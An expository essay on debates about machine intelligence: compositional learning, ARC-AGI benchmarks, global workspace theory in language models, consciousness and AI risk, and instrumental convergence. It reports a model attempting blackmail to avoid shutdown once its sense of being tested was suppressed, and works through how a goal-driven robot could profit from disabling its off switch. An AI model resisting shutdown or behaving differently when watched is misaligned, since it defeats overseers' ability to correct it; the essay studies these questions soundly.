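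The connectionists, as defenders of networks called themselves, had several replies. Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 how a network could represent structure without giving each thought its own unit. Suppose that the network represents John as the numbers (1, 0) and Mary as (0, 1). Adding them gives (1, 1), whoever loves whom. Smolensky's method first multiplies each person by a second set of numbers for their role, with (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved one. The sum is then a small grid:

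| | "John loves Mary": lover | "John loves Mary": loved | "Mary loves John": lover | "Mary loves John": loved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two thoughts now differ, and the network can find the lover by multiplying the grid by the numbers for that role. In a realistic network, the people and roles would be long lists of numbers, and every unit would help represent every thought.

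Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that the parts of a real symbol are present whenever the whole is, so those parts can affect what happens next, whereas "John" has to be calculated from Smolensky's grid. But David Chalmers had trained a network to turn compressed codes for active sentences into codes for passive ones without first unpacking the codes. It also worked on sentences it hadn't been trained on, so a network can apparently use a sentence's structure without extracting its parts.

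The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a grammar that allows "John loves Mary" but has no rule for "Mary loves John". So symbolic theories also need to explain why people have a systematic grammar. This weakens step 3 considerably and lets connectionists offer their own explanation, that a network becomes systematic by learning from a systematic world and language.

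### Training a network to combine words

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks learn this. They trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions. During training the networks saw "jump" only on its own, but saw other verbs in many combinations. They then had to carry out new commands such as "jump twice", which a child who knows both words would find easy. The best network got only about 1 per cent of these commands right.

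Five years later, Lake and Baroni kept a standard kind of network and changed its training. They first taught 25 people a small invented language using 14 examples. "Dax" meant a red circle, "zup" meant a yellow one, and "dax fep" meant three red circles, so "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles. Other words reversed the order of two items or put one between two copies of another. People's answers followed the rules 80.7 per cent of the time.

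The network trained on 100,000 small tasks like this, each with its own grammar. Because the words changed meaning from task to task, memorising what "dax" meant did not help, and the network had to work out the rules from each task's examples. On the test that people had taken, it scored 82.4 per cent. A version of the method also reduced errors on commands like "jump twice" to below 1 per cent.

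This result counters Fodor and Pylyshyn's strongest practical claim, since nobody had built symbols or grammar rules into the network. But the network failed completely on tests that required new kinds of sentence structure or longer outputs than those in its training. It made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word as one circle, but Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into its training answers. It also practised on 100,000 invented grammars, which no child does, so the experiment shows one way to become systematic, but people may do it differently.

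Large language models learn from far more varied text, and they have no trouble with "Mary loves John". In 2023, however, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. A symbolic database would not have this problem, because one entry linking the two could be searched from either end. The models could make the same inference when the fact was in the prompt, so the gap was in how they stored and recalled facts.

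### What people bring to a new task

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman asked the wider question of why people need so few examples. One of their cases was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes while avoiding animals and cold water. A well-known network, DQN, scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player, even though it had practised for about 924 hours of game time and the player for about two.

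Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to several things that a person brings to the game or does while learning it:

- **Intuitive physics.** People already expect objects to last, to move continuously and to support or block each other, so they don't have to discover that an ice floe is an object.
- **Intuitive psychology.** People see some figures as agents with goals, and will guess that a bear walking towards them is a threat.
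- **Causal models.** They look for what produces an effect. After seeing a block appear on the igloo when they land on a floe, they try another floe.
- **Composition.** They build new ideas from known ones, such as a route made of familiar jumps.
- **Learning to learn.** Experience of other games tells them which kinds of rule are likely.

People can change goals immediately. Someone who has learned the video game Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, or finish just ahead of a friend, without hundreds of hours of new practice.

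Lake and two colleagues had already built a program along these lines for handwritten characters. It treated each character as a small procedure for drawing strokes, learned from other alphabets how strokes usually combine, and could then recognise a new character from one example. Its error rate was 3.3 per cent when picking the match from 20 characters, compared with 4.5 per cent for people. This is good evidence that composition, causal models and learning to learn help a system learn from few examples. But the program's designers had supplied the idea of a stroke, and it could handle only characters.

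Later systems closed some of the gap without most of this list. EfficientZero, published in 2021, had no built-in psychology, but it learned its own model of each game and used it to search ahead. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was slightly above the human one.

The difference in total training is harder to dismiss. A child hears at most about 100 million words by about age 13, while developers train large language models on more than ten trillion fragments of text, at least 100,000 times as many. A model may learn a new game quickly because it has already read about thousands of others. *The New Associationism* (2026), which argues that AI may still tell us something about how people learn, accepts the difference in training and adds that AI uses learning procedures with no known counterpart in the brain.

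### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can "buy" skill at any particular task with enough built-in knowledge or practice, so skill alone says little about intelligence. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. In a simplified form, each task contributes:

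generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the finished skill goes beyond what the training examples required. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it has taken in since. Suppose two programs each start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If the first needs experience of 0.3, it scores 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. If the second needs 4.8, it scores 0.5 / 5, or 0.1. The full definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it cannot be computed exactly.

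Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid has green squares on a black background, some forming closed loops and others forming lines with gaps. The second grid is the same, except that every black square inside a closed loop is yellow. The solver then gets a new grid and has to colour in the right squares without any instructions.

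Most adults see this rule within seconds. Finding it takes only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, a restriction meant to put people and machines on the same footing. Machines did badly for years, and the best program in a 2020 contest solved only about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computation. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

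### From 0.50 per cent to 99.9

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a different kind of test made up of small games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to work out both by experimenting, and then plan.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that an AI's score on each level is (human moves / AI moves)², capped at 1. If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 per cent. The human move count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would not get full marks either. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A model that finished every level with 26 per cent more moves than the reference player would score about 63 per cent.

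These are the main results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish:

| Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the March launch | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The launch figure is for Claude Opus 4.6 and comes from a revision ARC Prize made in April. The best score in the original release was 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

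ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the number of moves Astra made on each level with the median for people who completed it. With OpenAI's own harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines, even after machines learned to finish the games.

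The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, and summarises a long conversation instead of losing the start of it. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness's memory limits in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At that time the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

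The gap therefore shows that a model's score can depend heavily on whether it can use its own earlier thinking, not that OpenAI's engineers solved the games for Astra. A harness can solve a game for a model. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test, but he accepts general settings that any customer can use, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Accepting a setting that lets a model use its earlier thinking seems fair, since a human player remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

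It is less clear what made the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the provider's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at the maximum setting. With so little reasoning to preserve, the better record of the game may have mattered more than the preserved reasoning, but ARC Prize's results don't separate the two. Astra's 99.9 per cent also can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, as many people did, because the scores come from different harnesses. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7, which is still a very large rise in a few months.

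### Has the test measured what Chollet meant?

The move count covers what a model learns in the game but not what it learned in training, which Chollet also counts as experience. Both Opus 5 and Astra came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so their developers could have trained them on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. There is some evidence that Opus 5 had this kind of advantage. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One game is not much evidence, and it doesn't show what Anthropic used in training.

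The test is also narrow, as ARC Prize acknowledges. Its games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, which is one reason ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Potapov objects that the player can usually see the whole state of the game, so the games do little to test whether a player can keep track of things out of sight.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has studied analogy for decades, has a different concern, that a right answer on such tests may come from the wrong rule. In 2023 she and two colleagues published ConceptARC, which tests each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside" or "above", with many variations. Someone who understands "inside" should solve nearly all of its variations. People solved 91 per cent of the puzzles, while GPT-4 solved about a third at best. By 2025 some models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, so Mitchell's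 group also asked for the rule behind each answer. The models' rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did. In the text version, each colour is a digit, so a model might find a pattern in the digits that has nothing to do with shapes.

In an interview, Mitchell said that dealing with novelty requires analogy and some collection of world models, and that she didn't think language models had that capacity yet (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). The interview was in March, before Opus 5 and Astra, whose results make her claim harder to defend as a prediction about performance. But her method still applies to them, because a score on ARC-AGI-3 does not measure whether a model would recognise the same idea in a very different setting. She also thinks that people are less general than they seem, and that much of their generality comes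 from living among other people.

### A theorem about learning from behaviour

Some researchers claim that learning from data can't produce a human-like mind at all. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present this as a mathematical theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real company and tries to build an AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, such as a question, with something a person did in it. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates her task. She can draw examples from a distribution D, and has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which:

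Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length of the situation's description, grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 5 of 100 possible replies are suitable, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program has to succeed only 5.01 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast.

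The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem already known to be hard, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver of that problem receives pairs of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, and has to say which of two cases is true: either a short program predicts every output correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to hold. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, the solver could run it on the pairs and check whether the resulting program beat chance. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so Dr Ingenia can't have one either. This relies on a standard but unproven assumption, roughly that some problems have no fast solution even though anyone can check a proposed answer quickly.

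Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" for human cognition. But Guerzhoy found a gap in the argument. In the informal version, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires Dr Ingenia's method to work for every distribution that a fast program can sample from, including ones no human would produce. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

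Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing "human behaviour" with "photographs and their labels". The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, which machines have done successfully since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Image networks succeeded partly because their layout suits the structure of natural pictures, and some other layout might suit human behaviour.

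The theorem could be saved if some part of human behaviour were unlearnable. Encryption by hand is a possible example, since nobody can learn a good cipher just from messages and their encrypted versions. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such work, and if the examples include what they wrote down, the learning problem may become much easier. If the secret key is removed from the data, no method can predict the result, but this is hardly an interesting limit on AI. He also notes that almost any complicated procedure people follow probably exists somewhere as computer code.

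This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about human minds. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the theorem. He doesn't claim that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, which is also unproven.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human language were intractable for any physical process, our existence would be an extraordinary accident, unless the assumption behind proofs of intractability is false. This argument counts against claims that nothing could build a human-like mind. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues' formal problem, because evolution did not start from recordings of human behaviour.

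### Where results can't settle the argument

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments, including LeCun's about world models, come down to the claim that a language model can't learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. Results can refute claims of this kind, and they have counted against several. An ordinary network learned to combine known words in new ways, and Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

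Fodor and Pylyshyn mainly asked why human thought is systematic, which no test score can explain. Lake and Baroni's network supports only one of the possible explanations. High scores also don't refute Lake, Ullman and colleagues' account of Frostbite, which could be entirely right about how people learn even though machines have found other ways to play. Their point about the amount of experience also holds if training counts as experience, as it does in Chollet's definition.

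Astra's notes from ARC-AGI-3 bear on the oldest of these disputes. The model recorded each game's state in its own compact code, with coordinates, rules and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In another set-up that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added separate programs for combat and for moving guards. Newell and Simon could fairly claim that this supports their view, because the whole system, network and notes together, was creating and changing symbolic expressions in order to act. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the network had ended up running a symbol system.

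But a person who does long division on paper also uses symbols, and this doesn't show that their neurons work the same way. The code Astra wrote shows that explicit symbols are useful to a network, but not that a network must contain them. Astra scored best with the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize could not read.

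## Shared workspace, self-monitoring and consciousness

Most of what a brain does never becomes conscious. People recognise faces and keep their balance without noticing the steps, and they can talk about or reason with only a small part of what their brains do. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how that small part differs from the rest.

### How a workspace works

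The theory has five steps:

1. Many specialised processes run at once. One handles faces, another speech and another movement, and mostly they can't use each other's results.
2. Their results compete for a shared store with very little room. A strong signal has an advantage, and so does one that matters to the current goal.
3. One content wins.
4. The store broadcasts it to all the processes.
5. Any of them can now use it.

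Suppose a driver is chatting to a passenger when a siren sounds. If the siren wins the competition for the workspace, the driver stops talking, checks the mirror, remembers the rule about making way and brakes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, hold that being conscious of the siren is nothing more than this.

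Some of the evidence comes from a 2001 experiment in which Stanislas Dehaene's group flashed words on a screen for 29 milliseconds. People could read the words when the screen was otherwise blank, but not when patterns called masks appeared just before and after. A masked word still activated visual areas involved in reading, and it made people quicker to respond to the same word a moment later. A visible word caused much stronger activity in those areas and also activated areas further forward in the brain. Later recordings showed that the difference appears after about 250 milliseconds. Activity from an unseen stimulus dies away, while activity from a seen one suddenly grows and spreads. Dehaene and Naccache call this sudden growth and spread ignition.

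The theory has also failed some tests. In 2025 a collaboration published results from 256 people, testing predictions it had fixed in advance. The theory predicted a second burst of brain activity when a picture disappeared, but the researchers generally did not find one.

LIDA, a cognitive architecture from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, implements the cycle as a program. It first builds a model of the current situation from its senses and memories. Small programs called attention codelets search the model, each for one kind of thing, such as a threat. They group what they find into coalitions, and LIDA broadcasts the coalition with the highest activation. LIDA uses the broadcast to retrieve possible actions, from which it chooses one, and to update its memories. An earlier version, IDA, found new postings for US Navy sailors and negotiated with them by e-mail. It could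 do little else, so a workspace is not sufficient for general intelligence.

### A workspace that nobody designed

Franklin's group built LIDA's workspace by hand. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar had formed in the company's Claude models during training. They searched for patterns of internal activity that make a model ready to produce a particular word, whether or not it goes on to produce it.

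For each fragment of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer of the network updates. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to h at one layer would alter the list at the final layer, for that fragment and all later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

The model computes its next word from h_final, so multiplying h by J estimates which words the current activity generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. J is an average because a single text would mix this general tendency with whatever the model was doing at the time. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens. They use the term "J-space" for the activity that a small number of the lens's word patterns can describe.

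In one test the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers exchanged the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also ran larger tests:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Exchange the unspoken step in 50 questions of this kind | The answer changed to match in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
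| Exchange only the part of the unspoken step that lies inside the J-space, or only the part outside it | 61% for the inside part and 28% for the outside part, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the J-space |
| Make the same exchange, such as China for France, in questions about capitals, languages and so on | 76 of 192 answers changed to match, or 101 with a stronger exchange |
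| Remove the ten strongest J-space patterns at each point, across many layers | Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions |

Another experiment separated flexible from routine processing. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently also represented the passage's language in another form, which was enough for writing but not for answering questions.

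The J-space also has some of the structure that the theory describes. It carries meaningful content only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network, and it never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time. The network's middle layers amplified J-space patterns about ten times as strongly as random ones, as one would expect of a broadcast. Researchers also saw something like ignition when they fed in a blend of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other.

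Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole architecture of the theory. They found no clearly separate specialised processes, and the broadcast happens in a single pass through the layers, whereas the brain sustains it with loops. The lens can identify only concepts whose names are a single fragment, and it doesn't show how concepts are related, such as who did what to whom. Some of its readings make no sense. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

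Most of these results come from a company studying its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, but they have an interest in their theory's success. They also list ways the models differ from people, including having no body and no lasting memory for events. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is less impressed. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), he notes that the debate has turned to whether the theory was stretched too far to fit. That objection affects what we call the J-space more than it affects the experiments. These models still rely on it for reasoning in several steps.

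The finding is good evidence that designers don't have to build a workspace in. Gurnee and colleagues found one even in a model that had only learned to predict text, before any training as an assistant. The finding is weaker evidence that every general intelligence must have a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing, since brains and language models both arrived at it. But the models learned from text written by people, and they all have the same basic kind of network, so they are not an independent second case. Removing the J-space shows that these models need it, but not that other designs would. Removing it also hurt their scores on school mathematics problems much less when they could write out their working than when they had to answer immediately, so written text can do part of a workspace's job.

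### Knowing what one knows

Self-monitoring, or metacognition, is one of the ten faculties on Google DeepMind's list. A student who has it knows which exam answers to check and which questions to skip. It is separate from a shared workspace, because a system could broadcast a fact to all its processes without recording how reliable the fact is.

Gurnee and colleagues found signs that a model can have a shared workspace without monitoring itself. Before its training as an assistant, their model had a workspace, the J-space, but no consistent point of view. After that training, the J-space contained reactions to the model's own behaviour. For example, the word "damn" appeared there when the researchers told the model not to think about something and it failed.

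One way to test self-monitoring is to ask for a confidence level with each answer. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Researchers often sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75 per cent. It gives another 40 at 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60 per cent. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. A low error doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 70 per cent of its answers right and claims 70 per cent confidence in every one has an error of zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

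Another way is to see whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered no more questions correctly than the older one, but it gave wrong answers about a third as often. OpenAI blamed much of the guessing on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", since a model trained to do well on them learns to guess. Poor self-monitoring may therefore be partly a learned behavior that training can change.

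Introspection, meaning accurate reports of one's own internal processes, is harder to test because a model can imitate the way people describe their thoughts. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. People also misreport their own thinking. Dehaene and Naccache cite experiments in which people explained choices they had not made.

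Researchers can get around imitation by planting a thought in a model and checking whether the model reports it. Later in 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Hoel says a 2026 paper by Shashwat Singh and colleagues found that the evidence for introspection could have another explanation.

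In a version of this test, Gurnee and colleagues started the model's answer for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model then named the planted concept in 54 per cent of trials. This fell to 9 per cent when they disabled the 1 per cent of the network's attention heads that best relay J-space content between positions in the text, while disabling other heads didn't lower it. This is good evidence that such reports can depend on the model's real internal state. But because the researchers supplied the opening claim, it doesn't show that the model would have noticed the thought by itself.

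### Whether danger requires consciousness

Intelligence, goal pursuit and consciousness can exist separately. They are combined in the idea that only a conscious machine could be dangerous, and films often show a machine that becomes self-aware and then turns on people. Intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Goal pursuit means choosing actions for their expected effect on some target, which even a chess engine does. Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it feels like to be that system. A workspace provides what philosophers call access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and speech. Whether it also produces feeling is disputed.

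In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen argues that consciousness does not in itself make AI a threat to humanity's survival. He sets aside deliberate misuse and considers systems that might act against people. Such a system would need both the ability to wipe out humanity and an objective that led it to do so. VanRullen imagines a magic wand that makes an AI conscious without changing its intelligence. Using it on a system with the intelligence of a mouse would make the system conscious but no more intelligent. He argues that the danger would increase only with greater intelligence.

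He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the reverse case. Russell argues that if experts analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race, learning that it would also be conscious should not change their prediction.

This argument is convincing up to a point. It doesn't depend on VanRullen's ranking of current AI as low in intelligence, which is much more doubtful. But Russell's example assumes that an unconscious program could be that capable, which would be false if some dangerous abilities required consciousness.

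The processes that produce consciousness might also be necessary for any sufficiently advanced intelligence, so that very capable systems would always be conscious. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy". If Dehaene and Naccache are right that consciousness is simply a workspace with self-monitoring, the J-space gives the idea some support, because the models lost most of their ability to reason in several steps without it. Even then, the harm would come from the reasoning, and a narrow program that only finds flaws in software might need no workspace at all.

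The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds that consciousness probably depends on having a living body that has to keep itself going. On this view, a program on ordinary chips would not be conscious, however well it reasoned. Functionalists reply that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. They imagine replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same work. The person would go on talking and reasoning as before, and it would be strange if their experience faded without their noticing.

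Seth's view would be a reason to worry less about dangerous AI only if advanced intelligence required consciousness, because ordinary computers could then never become that intelligent. But Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separate, and nobody has shown that any ability requires experience itself, rather than a mechanism such as broadcasting. If the functionalists are right, a dangerous machine might be conscious, but people would have the same reasons to fear what it could do.

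Access and self-monitoring affect danger more directly than experience does. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) predicts that functional consciousness, unlike experience, will increase with intelligence and so matter for safety. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 an invented scenario in which an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. While the model read the e-mails, both "leverage" and "fake" appeared in its J-space. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The model's recognition that it was in a test had hidden a harmful tendency from the testers, whether or not the model felt anything. The lens can help reveal such tendencies, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

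Consciousness might also make a machine safer. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that empathy depends on consciousness, and that computers without it are in effect sociopaths. VanRullen accepts that sharing another being's feelings seems to require having feelings, but adds that having them may not be enough. History supports his caution, since the people who have tortured and killed others were conscious, and many could feel empathy for their own families. A conscious machine might also have interests of its own to defend.

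Hoel therefore wants to build machines that are as unlikely as possible to be conscious, and that have good reason to believe they are not. He argues that such a machine could not object to being switched off on the grounds that it would suffer, and that people would have no reason to give it rights or let it replace them. MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) raises the related worry that people who mistook an unconscious AI for a conscious one might put human safety at risk for its sake. In both cases the danger comes partly from people's or machines' beliefs about consciousness, which could be wrong. Hoel's proposal would still leave much of the risk in place. He accepts that an unconscious machine could deceive people or help them to do harm, and that it might resist being switched off because it had some other goal.

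## Whether a machine needs human drives to seek power or survival

A machine would need a reason to resist being switched off. In people, the reason is mostly a drive, which is a motive built into a creature or system, such as hunger, fear or the wish for status. A machine without drives could still have instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it achieve something else. The dispute is over whether instrumental goals alone could make a machine protect itself or gather power.

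### Elephants, orangutans and horns

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 opinion article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. They described intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, but said it doesn't supply the goal. They compared it to horns, which are useful in a fight but don't make an animal want to fight. In their account, natural selection built survival instincts into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals. Intelligence then helped our primate ancestors win status, so we associate it with the urge to dominate. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

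Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. Their evidence comes from two of the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females don't seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over females.

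The animals do show that intelligence can exist without much of an urge to dominate. They don't show that it can exist without a drive to survive, since elephants and orangutans of both sexes try to stay alive. They also don't rule out that an intelligent system might take control for some other reason, as a farmer might drain a marsh to plant crops without any urge to dominate the frogs.

### The coffee robot

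Stuart Russell gave such a reason in a Facebook discussion of the article, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent collects rewards as it moves between states by choosing actions. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would switch the robot off. The robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

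In a milder version, the robot can only disable its own off switch. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1, that the person will switch the robot off on the way with probability 0.1, and that disabling the switch is free. The expected values are:

leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

disable it: 1 × 1 = 1

So the robot disables the switch, even though survival has no value of its own in this calculation. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so anyone can then turn it off. That is true when the goal is a single cup. But if the goal is to fetch a cup every day for 1,000 days, with the same risk each day and nobody to switch the robot back on, it would fetch about 9 cups on average by leaving the switch alone and 1,000 by disabling it.

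The other objections and remedies in the debate change the sum for a single cup as follows:

| Situation | Leave the switch | Disable it | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling is free | 0.9 | 1 | Disable |
| Disabling costs 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Disable |
| Disabling costs 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Leave |
| People retaliate with probability 0.3 and stop the coffee | 0.9 | 0.7 | Leave |
| The objective includes a penalty of 10 for disabling | 0.9 | −9 | Leave |
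| The person uses the switch only when the coffee would do harm worth −5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Leave |

If disabling the switch reduces the robot's payoff by c cups, the robot gets 1 − c, so it disables the switch only if c is below 0.1. LeCun argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, and he is right in this case, because a small inconvenience is enough to stop the robot. In the 1,000-day version, however, the reduction would have to exceed 991 cups to stop it.

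Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they may fight back or build robots to protect themselves. If people retaliate with probability r, and the robot loses the coffee when they do, disabling the switch has an expected value of 1 − r. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone if r is above 0.1. The threat of retaliation protects people only while the robot expects retaliation to succeed, and a robot that could act in secret might put r close to 0. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have alternatives to killing, such as a force field around its switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

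LeCun's main answer was that designers would include safeguard terms in the objective. Leaving them out, he said, would be like building cars without brakes. In this example, any penalty above 0.1 works, but it is harder to decide what the penalty should cover. If it covers only the switch, and the robot can lock the kitchen door to keep the person out, locking the door yields 1 with no penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to add them all to an objective.

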